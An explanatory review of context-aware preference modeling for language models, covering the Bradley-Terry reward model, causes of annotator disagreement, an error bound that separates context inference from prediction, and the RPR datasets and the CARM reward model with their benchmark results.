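# Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models

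## Why preference judgments are ambiguous, and how stating a context divides the problem

Context-aware preference modeling predicts which of two answers from a language model people will prefer by first stating the circumstances behind the request, then judging the answers for those circumstances. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave a mathematical argument for this split and built datasets to test how well models perform the second step. Developers usually ask someone which answer is better without stating the circumstances, then train on the reply.

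### Training from pairwise choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators answer preference queries, each of which shows them a prompt with two candidate answers and asks them to pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a given prompt. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

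Annotators supply choices, though, and a reward model has to produce scores. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

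Now suppose ten annotators split seven to three. The best-fitting gap is about 0.85, which yields 70 percent. The same gap would fit ten people who all find A slightly better but waver a little, or seven who strongly want A and three who strongly want B, so a single score cannot distinguish these groups. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that actual reward models did not even capture how divided annotators were. The models put about as wide a gap between answers that divided annotators as between answers on which annotators agreed, even after training on every individual vote instead of the majority's.

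### How often annotators agree, and why they might not

Pitis and colleagues put agreement between annotators at roughly 65 percent, based on two sources that measured different things. For *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that Li, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, four crowdworkers each judged answers to about 650 instructions, and one worker's choice matched the majority of the other three 65.7 percent of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the human majority 62.2 percent of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used 58 judges who were more skilled, mostly graduate students. Two of them agreed on 63 percent of votes about the first turn of a conversation and 67 percent about the second. But these judges could also declare a tie, so chance agreement was 33 percent. Among votes that named a winner,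 agreement rose to 81 and 82 percent, where chance agreement was 50 percent.

So 65 percent describes the crowdworkers fairly but is misleading for the graduate students, who mostly agreed when they had a clear preference. A good deal of disagreement still needs to be explained.

One explanation draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1970 called a value judgment "basic" if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances" and "non-basic" otherwise. The judgment that lying is wrong might be basic for someone who would hold it whatever the facts. Pitis and colleagues argue that many preference queries, perhaps most, ask for non-basic judgments, which one more piece of information could reverse. They give the example of two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", one that starts from light coming from the sun and another that uses an imagined flashlight. The first is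 better if the prompt includes an instruction to be scientific, but the second is better if the instruction is to explain it to a five-year-old.

The question alone is an underspecified prompt because it fits several intents, and the best answer depends on which one is meant. An annotator who sees only the question has to imagine who is asking it. Two annotators may imagine different people and disagree, even though they would have agreed if they had known who was asking. The reward model is then trained on their judgments, with no record that they were based on guesses.

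### Is missing context really the cause?

Sen's distinction explains how missing context could produce disagreement, but not how much. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair. Leaving aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these cases by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. The last column below is a judgment about what a stated context could do, and goes beyond their analysis.

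| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could a stated context settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Yes, by fixing the reading |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | If it gives the wanted length |
| Format | 20% | 32% | If it gives the wanted layout |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | If it describes the reader |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Only in part |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% | If it states a policy |
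| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | No |

If missing context means only that a request has two valid readings, it accounts for about a fifth of the disagreements. If it also includes preferences such as "keep it short", it might account for most of them. But this broader definition can cover almost any preference, even an annotator's liking for bullet points, so saying that missing context causes disagreement comes close to saying that annotators have different preferences.

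Researchers who study annotation make similar distinctions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates annotators' mistakes from items that do not contain enough information to determine a label, and treats subjectivity as a further source of low agreement. Retraining annotators may reduce mistakes, but it cannot supply a fact that the prompt leaves out. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for slips and unclear guidelines, and counts disagreement that comes from personal beliefs as signal worth keeping. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that whether the variation is systematic determines whether there is any structure for a model to learn. The context-aware approach assumes that much of the variation is systematic and that a sentence or two of text can capture it.

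Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Contextualized Evaluations*, adding context to see whether people agreed more. They started with 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets and kept the 1,881 that three language models all judged to need further context. For each query, the models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a model might ask whether the user has hypertension and give "yes" as a possible answer. Human checkers judged roughly 76 percent of a sample of the follow-up questions to be important.

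The researchers then compared three pairs of language models under three conditions. In the ordinary condition, neither the models nor the judges saw any context. In the second, only the judges saw the context. In the third, both the models and the judges saw it. Three people judged each of 100 examples per model pair and condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings, and five language models also judged each pair.

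The reported gain in agreement of 3 to 10 percentage points is for language-model judges. For human judges, the reported gain is about 3 to 5 points. The cleanest comparison holds the answers fixed and gives the context only to the judges. In that comparison, human agreement rose from 70.7 to 75.0 percent for one model pair, from 66.0 to 71.3 for another and from 71.3 to 74.0 for the third, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The only significant human gain, 8.7 points, came when the models were also given the context, which changed the answers. People in the context conditions also checked each answer against every follow-up question before giving an overall preference, and this checklist may by itself increase agreement.

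These percentages are not comparable with the earlier 65 percent, because Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judgments that matched the majority label, and each judge's own vote counted toward that majority. Three judges picking at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would average about 63 percent on this measure.

Context also changed which model judges preferred. Without it, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 percent to 40. When both the models and the judges had the context, GPT-4o led by 53 percent to 33. When only the judges saw the context, human judges kept the same leader in all three model pairs, while language-model judges switched leaders in all three, once from a near tie. Human judges therefore switched leaders only when the models could tailor their answers to the context, so those switches partly reflect which model tailors better.

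Some disagreement remains no matter how much context is given. Malaviya and colleagues found that human agreement was 77 to 83 percent on examples where one answer satisfied more of the follow-up conditions than the other. These should be the easy cases, yet about one judgment in five still departed from the majority. People who know exactly who is asking can still disagree about whether a missing detail matters more than a clumsy structure. They can also overlook a factual error, or find two poems equally good and pick one anyway. Missing context does cause some disagreement, but the measured effect of supplying it to human judges is small.

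### Two steps and a model of intent

Pitis and colleagues propose stating the context instead of leaving annotators to guess it. First, a person or model chooses a context, which is added text that supplies what the prompt leaves out, such as a criterion, a scenario or a user profile. Then a judge decides which answer is better given that context. This judgment is called the context-specific preference. They do not present the idea as new. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that less ambiguous labeling tasks might work better, and developers already supply context through system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's messages. Much less was known about how well models judge answers given such context.

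*Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* analyzes the split by starting from the intent behind a prompt. An intent *i* covers everything the user wants, including what they did not write down. The utility u(*i*, *y*) measures how well an answer *y* serves that intent, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these utilities once the intent is fixed. A user with intent *i* writes a prompt *x*, which reveals the intent only partly. An annotator infers a likely intent, or a distribution over intents, from *x* and chooses between answers accordingly.

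A context *z* narrows the spread. In the formal model, contexts divide the possible intents into groups that do not overlap, and p(*z*) is the probability that an intent behind the prompt belongs to group *z*. The utility of an answer to the bare prompt is then its average utility across contexts, weighted by p(*z*). Economists call this expected utility. Score differences average in the same way. If D(*z*) is the true difference between two answers in context *z*, the true overall difference is

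D = Σ p(*z*) D(*z*)

where Σ means a sum over all contexts. A reward model has its own estimate M(*z*) of the difference in each context and, at least implicitly, its own weights q(*z*), so its overall difference is M = Σ q(*z*) M(*z*). Working out those weights is context inference.

### The bound on reward error

The quantity of interest is the error |D − M|, the distance between the true difference and the model's. Written out,

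D − M = Σ p(*z*) D(*z*) − Σ q(*z*) M(*z*)

The two sums differ in both their weights and their scores, which makes them awkward to compare. The trick is to add and subtract one mixed term, Σ p(*z*) M(*z*), which pairs the true weights with the model's scores. Rearranging gives

D − M = Σ p(*z*) [D(*z*) − M(*z*)] + Σ M(*z*) [p(*z*) − q(*z*)]

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Hence

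|D − M| ≤ Σ p(*z*) |D(*z*) − M(*z*)| + Σ |M(*z*)| |p(*z*) − q(*z*)|

The first sum, the context-weighted prediction error, measures the model's error in predicting preferences within each context, with more weight on common contexts. The second, the preference-weighted inference error, measures its error in inferring which contexts apply, with more weight on contexts where the model predicts a large difference between the answers.

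This example uses the sky question again, with invented numbers. Answer A is the flashlight explanation, answer B is the scientific one, and a positive difference favors A.

| | Novice | Expert | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| True score difference | +2 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Model's score difference | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The true total is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, so A is better overall. The model's total is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.5, so it wrongly picks B, and its error is 1.0. The prediction part of the bound is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the inference part is 1.5 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The bound is therefore 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the actual error. The gap arises because the model understates both A's lead among novices and B's lead among experts, and these mistakes partly cancel in the real total,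 whereas the bound adds their absolute values.

Splitting the problem also shows where the error in this example comes from. The model picks the right answer within each context, but its probabilities for the contexts are wrong. With the true probabilities and the model's own scores, the total becomes 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 = +0.3, which favors A. If we keep the model's probabilities and use perfect scores instead, the total stays at −0.5. More training on novice and expert preferences would therefore not have fixed the model's choice, because the model needs a more accurate estimate of who is asking.

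Often only one context applies, and the model guesses which. The bound then simplifies to the model's error in the true context plus the difference between its judgments in the true and guessed contexts. If a novice asks and the model guesses an expert, these terms are 0.5 and 4, which add up to the actual error of 4.5. A wrong guess adds nothing to this bound when the model would judge the answers the same way in both contexts, but wrong weights increase the general bound even then.

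### What the bound leaves unproved

Pitis and colleagues describe two extremes in how finely contexts can be divided. With no context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error is prediction error, as in ordinary preference modeling. At the other extreme, the context could be "The preferred response is" followed by the answer itself. Prediction is then trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as writing the best answer. They conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes, and hope for contexts that are short enough to infer and informative enough to settle many queries at once.

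The inequality bounds the error of any model that goes through contexts, good or bad, but it does not show that splitting the problem lowers the error, because it does not compare that model with one that scores the bare prompt directly. A direct model that happened to output +0.3 in the example would beat the two-step model without using any information about novices or experts. The bound does support a conditional claim that if a model judges accurately once it has the right context, the remaining problem is finding the context. Whether models do judge accurately has to be tested, so the authors built datasets in which a change of context reverses the preference.

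Expected utility is also an assumption, and it can change which response is preferred. Suppose 70 percent of askers are novices with a difference of +1 and 30 percent are experts with a difference of −3. The average is −0.2, so expected utility favors B. But if annotators imagine novices and experts in those proportions and vote by the Bradley-Terry formula, about 53 percent of the votes go to A. Standard training learns from votes, so ordinary preference data would not, in general, teach a reward model the "true" difference in the bound. *Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* acknowledges this and defends expected utility as a reasonable ideal for annotation, but someone who would rather follow the majority has grounds to reject it.

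The practical case for the method also rests on a hypothesis about cost. Pitis and colleagues suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers, in which case paying annotators to write down contexts as well as preferences would teach a model more per label. They say their experiments with user profiles give this "some support". Those experiments measured how well a profile predicts the choices a language model made while following that profile. They did not compare the cost of context labels and preference labels, or train models on equal budgets of each.

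## The preference-reversal datasets and how they were built

Ordinary preference data is a poor test of how well models judge in a given context, because one of the two answers is often better under almost any reading, so a model can pick it without using the context.

A high score on Preference Bench is weak evidence that a model has taken the criterion into account. Each preference query in this test set has its own criterion, but Pitis and colleagues found that models score almost as well without the criterion as with it. The test set is used in *Prometheus 2* (2024), which presents language models trained to grade other models' answers. A small general model also scores fairly close to a specialist. PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters, gets 82 percent right, while a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 model trained on the same kind of data as the test set gets 93 percent.

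### Pairs that reverse

In their own Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets, Pitis and colleagues attached two contexts to every prompt and pair of answers. Answer A is better in one context and answer B in the other. A judge that ignores the context picks the same answer both times and is right only once, so it scores exactly 50 percent no matter how well it judges answers in general.

Scores above 50 percent are also easy to interpret. A judge can get both contexts of a pair right, one of them, or neither, which gives

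accuracy = 1/2 + (share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong) / 2

If a judge is 80 percent accurate and never gets both judgments for a pair wrong, it correctly reverses its choice on 60 percent of pairs and keeps the same choice on the other 40 percent.

RPR supplies the context, which leaves only the prediction error in the bound on reward error. But accuracy only measures whether the model's score difference M(*z*) has the right sign. A model that turns a slight preference into an overwhelming one is still counted as correct, even though the exaggeration could change the result of averaging over several contexts.

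### Criteria and scenarios

Contexts in RPR Criteria name the quality that the better answer should have, while those in RPR Scenarios describe a situation from which the judge must infer which quality matters. Pitis and colleagues illustrate both with a prompt about pineapple on pizza. The example below keeps that subject, but its wording is invented. Answer A is a mock trial of the pineapple for crimes against cheese, and answer B explains how sweetness and acid balance salty toppings.

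| | Context favoring A | Context favoring B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Makes the reader laugh | Explains how the flavors work together |
| Scenario | "I'm giving a toast for a friend who orders pineapple on everything." | "I run a pizzeria and I'm planning next month's menu." |

When given the criterion, the judge only has to find the answer that fits the description. The scenario also requires it to infer that a toast should probably be funny, or that a restaurant owner probably wants to know about taste. The scenario is closer to ordinary use because real users are more likely to mention a toast than to write out a grading criterion.

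### From 42,000 prompts to 11,000 pairs

Pitis and colleagues started with about 42,000 prompts that have no single correct answer, taken from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A prompt such as "What is 7 times 8?" would not work, because no reasonable context makes 54 a better answer than 56.

They then sampled categories, such as humor or scientific rigor, and had GPT-4 Turbo write a pair of criteria from them, with answers to match. The criteria are specific to the prompt. For example, for a request for a house layout in HTML and CSS, a criterion in the user-friendliness category is "Provides clear and easy-to-follow instructions for implementing the design." Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) reprint this example in *MiCRo*, a later study that uses the data.

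GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued its own output, and a strict filter based on these critiques left about 32,000 pairs. The next step added scenarios that imply each criterion without stating it, and further filtering left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair has two contexts, so the test set contains 2,000 preference queries with criteria and 2,000 with scenarios.

To check the labels, the authors themselves judged 100 queries of each form without seeing the intended answer. They agreed with it on 97 percent of the criteria queries and 95 percent of the scenario queries, so very few of the labels look wrong. The samples are small, however, and the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 91 to 99 percent for criteria and 89 to 98 percent for scenarios.

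### Easier than real requests

The gap between these figures and the 65 percent agreement on ordinary preference queries doesn't show that context removes most disagreement, because the filters had already removed pairs without a clear winner and the judges knew how the pairs were built. Malaviya and colleagues did not select answers for clear winners, and their human judges still often disagreed when they had the context. The RPR check shows that the labels follow from the contexts, but it provides little evidence about how often strangers would agree on a real request.

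The data is synthetic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and answers and helped decide which pairs to keep, so a judge model that has similar tendencies may have an advantage. An answer written to satisfy a criterion may do so more obviously than an ordinary answer would, or even repeat the criterion's wording. Most of the prompts are in English, and each is a single request with no prior conversation.

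Another limit of the reversal design is that every context in RPR affects which response is preferred, so the judge never has to decide whether a context is relevant. A real user's profile might mention a nut allergy, a dislike of exclamation marks and a degree in chemistry, most of which are irrelevant to a given question.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, combines 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 user profiles. Like RPR, it balances the answers so that a judge without the profile should do no better than chance. The best models chose correctly more than 99 percent of the time when they saw only the relevant value and style preferences, but stayed below 75 percent when they saw the full profile, which includes about 200 statements of the user's values.

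The 99 percent figure partly reflects how the dataset was built, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 made every choice correctly when given the relevant information. But this filter also makes unclear answers an unlikely cause of the drop. Ghate and colleagues call their synthetic setup a "controlled upper bound" on how well models can follow a user's preferences, and RPR scores are probably best read the same way.

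### The Multifaceted data

At about the same time, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, built a larger dataset with system prompts as the context. They mainly wanted to train a model that writes answers to suit the user, but they also trained a reward model on the data.

The researchers collected 65,653 instructions from existing preference datasets, after removing those that seemed to specify a preference already, such as a request to answer as if to a five-year-old. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, with examples drawn from 107 values that the researchers had written by hand. It then turned each set into a system prompt and wrote an answer to go with it.

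Like Pitis and colleagues, they gave GPT-4 Turbo categories to work from. On ten samples, they also let it invent preferences freely. Some of these preferences had nothing to do with the task, such as one for nutritional benefits in a math problem about apples.

Lee and colleagues' data has three answers per instruction, each written for a different system prompt, so it could almost be rearranged into reversals. But they made only one comparison per instruction. They picked one system prompt and used the answer written for it as the preferred one and an answer written for another system prompt as the rejected one. If they made these choices at random, a judge that ignores the system prompt should average about 50 percent over many pairs, but no single pair shows whether the judge would change its choice in a different context.

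To check quality, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, rated 20,000 of the system prompts for relevance and specificity, and 69 percent scored at least 4 out of 5. These ratings do not measure whether the rejected answer is worse under the chosen system prompt, which RPR's filter was meant to check. The test set, Multifaceted Bench, had more human review. Annotators checked 945 instances, of which 921 remained. Each has a reference answer and a scoring rubric, because the benchmark mainly tests how well models write.

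### Later uses of RPR

Two studies from 2025, with four authors in common, sorted RPR's queries into categories. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to recover several kinds of preference from ordinary choices. They computed the difference between a model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, found the directions in which these differences varied most, and used each direction as a small reward model. To adapt to a category such as humor, they weighted the directions by how well each predicted five labeled choices from that category.

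On five RPR categories, this raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model from 71 to 90 percent. Random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 77 or 85 percent depending on the distribution they were drawn from, so a good part of the gain came from the five labeled choices. Five may be enough because the same kind of answer tends to be preferred across a category's queries, such as the funnier one for humor.

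Shen and colleagues used nine categories and brought the written context back in. Their method, MiCRo, keeps a 3-billion-parameter reward model fixed and trains several scoring heads on top of it, each of which gives an answer its own score. A small network called a router assigns each head *k* a weight w(*k*) according to the prompt. The predicted preference is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ w(*k*) σ(score of A from head *k* − score of B from head *k*)

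This averages probabilities, whereas Pitis and colleagues average score differences. Averaging probabilities works like a vote, so it can favor a different answer than expected utility would, as in the earlier example of novices and experts.

The heads learn from plain preference labels, with no record of which criterion produced which choice, yet they still specialize. On RPR, one head got every clarity query right but only 28 percent of those on linguistic creativity, while another got 28 percent on clarity and 95 percent on linguistic creativity. To train the router to choose between them, the researchers put the criterion before the prompt and used 50 such examples per category, 450 in all. Each training step increases the weights of heads that predicted the recorded choice well and reduces the others, and the router learns to produce the adjusted weights from the text.

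MiCRo averaged 82.2 percent over the nine categories, compared with 65.9 percent for a single head trained on the same preference labels. The last column of this table shows results for a single head trained on a large general preference dataset instead of RPR.

| Category | Single head, RPR | MiCRo, RPR | Single head, general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47% | 92% | 87% |
| Creativity | 68% | 63% | 68% |
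| Scientific rigor | 33% | 81% | 93% |
| User-friendliness | 80% | 87% | 61% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 75% | 65% |
| Pedagogical effectiveness | 65% | 79% | 81% |
| Linguistic creativity | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 86% | 92% |
| Humor | 88% | 91% | 94% |
| Average | 66% | 82% | 80% |

Much of MiCRo's lead comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. A single head trained on RPR's labels has to learn from contradictory choices, and it ended up favoring creative answers over rigorous ones. The head trained on general data nearly matched MiCRo without any training on RPR. When Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo on the same general data, it averaged 81 percent, only one point more than the single head.

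These figures cannot be compared with the scores of CARM, the context-aware reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained on RPR. They tested CARM on both contexts of each pair, so a judge that ignores context would score 50 percent. Shen and colleagues tested on 699 queries picked by category, which may not keep a pair's two contexts together. If the humor context stays and its opposite drops out, a judge that always prefers the funnier answer does well. The 80 percent from general data suggests that ignoring context no longer limits a judge to 50 percent. The training also differed, since MiCRo's router was trained on 450 examples with a context and CARM on the full training set.

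GPT-4 Turbo generated the RPR data, and the human check covered 200 queries, though Shen and colleagues also describe the answer pairs as "human-labeled". Their RPR results therefore measure how well MiCRo recovers the preferences that GPT-4 Turbo wrote into the data. They don't show whether people with those criteria in mind would choose the same answers.

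## How well reward models judge when the context is given

Pitis and colleagues used RPR for training as well as testing. They started with an existing reward model built on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This reward model had learned general preferences from public datasets and took only a prompt and an answer as input. They finetuned it on RPR to create CARM, the context-aware reward model.

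### How CARM was trained

The training set had 33,667 examples: 10,167 RPR queries with criteria, 10,167 with scenarios and 13,333 ordinary queries from UltraFeedback. For each RPR pair, the researchers randomly picked one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios, so CARM was never trained on both criteria for the same two answers. If the picks were independent, though, the criterion and the scenario favored different answers in about half of the pairs.

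The UltraFeedback queries had no contexts, so the researchers attached generic ones, such as "Overall quality", "The Assistant is a state-of-the-art chatbot" or just "N/A", presumably to preserve the model's general judgment when a context gives no specific criteria. With no context at all, CARM still judged about as well as the original model, scoring within half a point of it on two ordinary benchmarks and two points above it on a third.

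The researchers finetuned CARM with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to some of them. One pass through the data took about eight hours on a single graphics processor. CARM scores each answer separately, given the context and the prompt, and picks the one with the higher score.

### Scores on four test sets

The comparison included two general-purpose language models, Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Both rated one answer at a time for how well it fit the context, without reasoning first. Llama 3 rated answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama 3 gave each. For example, a 70 percent probability of 5 and a 30 percent probability of 6 would give a score of 5.3. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities were not available, so its score was the whole number it wrote, from 1 to 10.

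| Judge, with context | RPR Criteria | RPR Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 91.5% |
| CARM (7B) | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% | 86.0% |

Without the context, all four judges scored between 50 and 52 percent on RPR and Multifaceted Bench. On Preference Bench, the context added at most about two points to any judge's score.

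The original reward model already did well on criteria without being trained to use them. Scenarios were harder for every judge, and finetuning improved scores most there, by 21 points compared with 12 on criteria. Among the Llama models, instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) mattered more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct version scored 85.0 percent on RPR Criteria, while the 70-billion version without that tuning scored 72.6.

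CARM's RPR scores are slightly higher than the 97 and 95 percent that the authors scored when they checked the labels by hand, but the difference is within the sampling error of a 100-query check. CARM had also trained on 20,334 examples from the same process, so it had seen this kind of data before, though not the test prompts.

### Does the training transfer?

Multifaceted Bench is a better test of transfer because CARM's training included none of its data. CARM scored 10.8 points higher on it than the original model, far more than chance would explain with 918 queries. The benchmark's system prompts look different from RPR's contexts, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote both, so the result shows that CARM transfers to a new format but doesn't show whether it transfers to contexts written by people.

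To see which data mattered, Pitis and colleagues trained the same starting model on other mixtures. The Preference Collection is the training set for Preference Bench, and the Multifaceted data is the training set from Lee and colleagues. An asterisk marks a score on the kind of data the model had trained on.

| Training data | RPR Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Reward Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
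| No further training | 74.9% | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Preference Collection | 79.8% | 64.1% | 87.0% |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted, UltraFeedback | 86.1% | 84.7%* | 86.2% |
| RPR, UltraFeedback (CARM) | 96.2%* | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| All four | 96.2%* | 86.3%* | 87.4% |

Training on 40,000 Preference Collection examples, each with its own criterion, made the model worse on Multifaceted Bench. Criteria in the training data are apparently not enough if the better answer is usually obvious without them. The RPR and Multifaceted data, where the context matters more, each improved results on the other's test set. RPR showed less of an advantage on Reward Bench, where training on the Preference Collection alone produced almost the same gain.

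The researchers repeated the finetuning on a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma. Its score rose from 76.1 to 96.8 percent on RPR Criteria and from 65.5 to 90.9 percent on RPR Scenarios, well above the original 7-billion-parameter model. On Multifaceted Bench it rose from 59.7 to 68.1 percent, which matched the original 7-billion-parameter model. So a small model can learn RPR's own task almost completely, but the finetuning helps it less on a different benchmark.

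### Why the comparison is unfair to GPT-4 Turbo

Whole-number ratings often produce ties. GPT-4 Turbo might give a 5 to two answers that Llama 3 would score at 5.3 and 5.4. The researchers broke such ties at random, so on average half of them count as errors. GPT-4 Turbo's 90.1 percent on RPR Criteria could mean that it made mistakes on about 10 percent of queries, or that it tied on about 20 percent and made no mistakes on the rest.

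General-purpose models also judge less accurately when they score answers one at a time. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared separate ratings with side-by-side judgments on 3,725 pairs that people had labeled under written criteria. The pairs cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. GPT-4o-mini scored 69 percent when it saw both answers together and 51 percent when it rated them separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72 and 53 percent, and four other models scored 18 to 29 points lower on separate ratings. GPT-4 Turbo was similarly inconsistent in the experiment with user profiles, where its separate ratings matched only 74 percent of the labels it had produced by comparing answers side by side.

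Single ratings are still worth testing because reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each answer. In 2024, CARM was better than GPT-4 Turbo at scoring individual answers, but the results don't show that it interpreted contexts better.

### Adding context to ordinary benchmarks

Pitis and colleagues also added contexts to two existing benchmarks where context is helpful but not necessary. HHH has 222 human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Reward Bench has 2,985 queries about chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers wrote one context for each category of query. For example, the context for coding is that the answer should contain working code without bugs.

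With context, the original reward model scored 90.5 percent on HHH and CARM scored 91.9 percent, a difference of about three queries. On Reward Bench, they scored 83.3 and 87.1 percent. Adding the context raised CARM's Reward Bench score by 3.3 points and the original model's by 1.5, but did not raise GPT-4 Turbo's.

Some of these contexts contain information that the designer of a system prompt wouldn't have in advance, although Pitis and colleagues liken them to system prompts written by designers who know their field. One part of Reward Bench mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The context calls for a refusal if the request is dangerous and a helpful, detailed answer if it is harmless. The judge therefore no longer has to distinguish the two kinds of request, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

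### When the context opposes the usual verdict

A judge may give the right answer because it followed the context, or because the context happened to match its usual preference. To tell these apart, Pitis and colleagues added two deliberately odd criteria to Preference Bench and to 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

Under the "nonsense" criterion, answers should be nonsensical and ratings random, so agreement with the original labels should fall to 50 percent. Under the "negative" criterion, answers should be bad examples and poor answers should get higher ratings, so agreement should fall well below 50 percent.

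| Judge | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model (7B) | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| CARM (7B) | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 45.2% | 28.9% | 35.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

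Llama 3 8B Instruct is the clearest failure. When told to prefer bad answers on Preference Bench, its choices still matched the original labels 86.5 percent of the time, almost as often as with no criterion.

CARM did best among the smaller models, but it still did poorly on negative criteria in Chatbot Arena, where it agreed with 51.8 percent of the votes. Without context it agrees with 77.2 percent, so reversing every verdict would have lowered agreement to 22.8 percent. The negative criteria disrupted its usual preferences without reversing them. The two large models came closer to a full reversal but also fell short.

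The nonsense test is harder to interpret because its criterion gives the judge conflicting instructions, to prefer nonsensical answers and to rate at random. Llama 3 70B Instruct's 28.9 percent on Preference Bench may come from preferring nonsensical answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score, close to the ideal 50 percent, may be partly due to the coin tosses that settled its ties.

The same weakness appears with sensible criteria written by people, so it isn't limited to synthetic ones. Jin and colleagues first recorded which answer each model preferred without a criterion, then compared its accuracy on criteria that favored that answer and criteria that favored the other. Accuracy was about 26 points lower on the second group for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the drop may occur because the two answers are more evenly matched on criteria that favor the generally weaker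 one.

RPR's scores set an upper limit on the same drop, because every pair has one context that agrees with the judge's usual choice and one that opposes it. The original reward model averaged 86.7 percent on criteria. Even if it was right every time the criterion agreed with its usual choice, it was right at least 73.4 percent of the time when the criterion opposed it. Its accuracy therefore dropped by at most 27 points on criteria and, by the same reasoning, at most 50 on scenarios. For CARM, the limits are 3 and 8 points.

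### Why reward models neglect context

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a related tendency in a reward model trained on ordinary preference data. They use "context" to mean the conversation before the answer, including the user's latest request. When they gradually deleted this text from the beginning, accuracy fell only from 72.0 to 68.5 percent with 90 percent of it deleted, and was still 61.8 percent with 97 percent deleted.

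Deleting text from the beginning leaves the end intact, and the researchers found that much of the relevant information is there, so this test may make the model seem less sensitive to context than it is. They also rewrote key parts of some conversations so that a previously good answer no longer fit, and the model still scored it highly.

Their remedy, AttnRM, changes the training objective. A language model marks the parts of the conversation that matter for judging the answer. Training then encourages the reward model to put its attention on those parts, where attention means the weights that determine how much each piece of text influences the result. A second term discourages it from putting all its attention on a few words. The researchers used AttnRM to train a language model to write summaries. Its summaries won 62 percent of comparisons against those from a model trained with a standard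 reward model and lost 29 percent.

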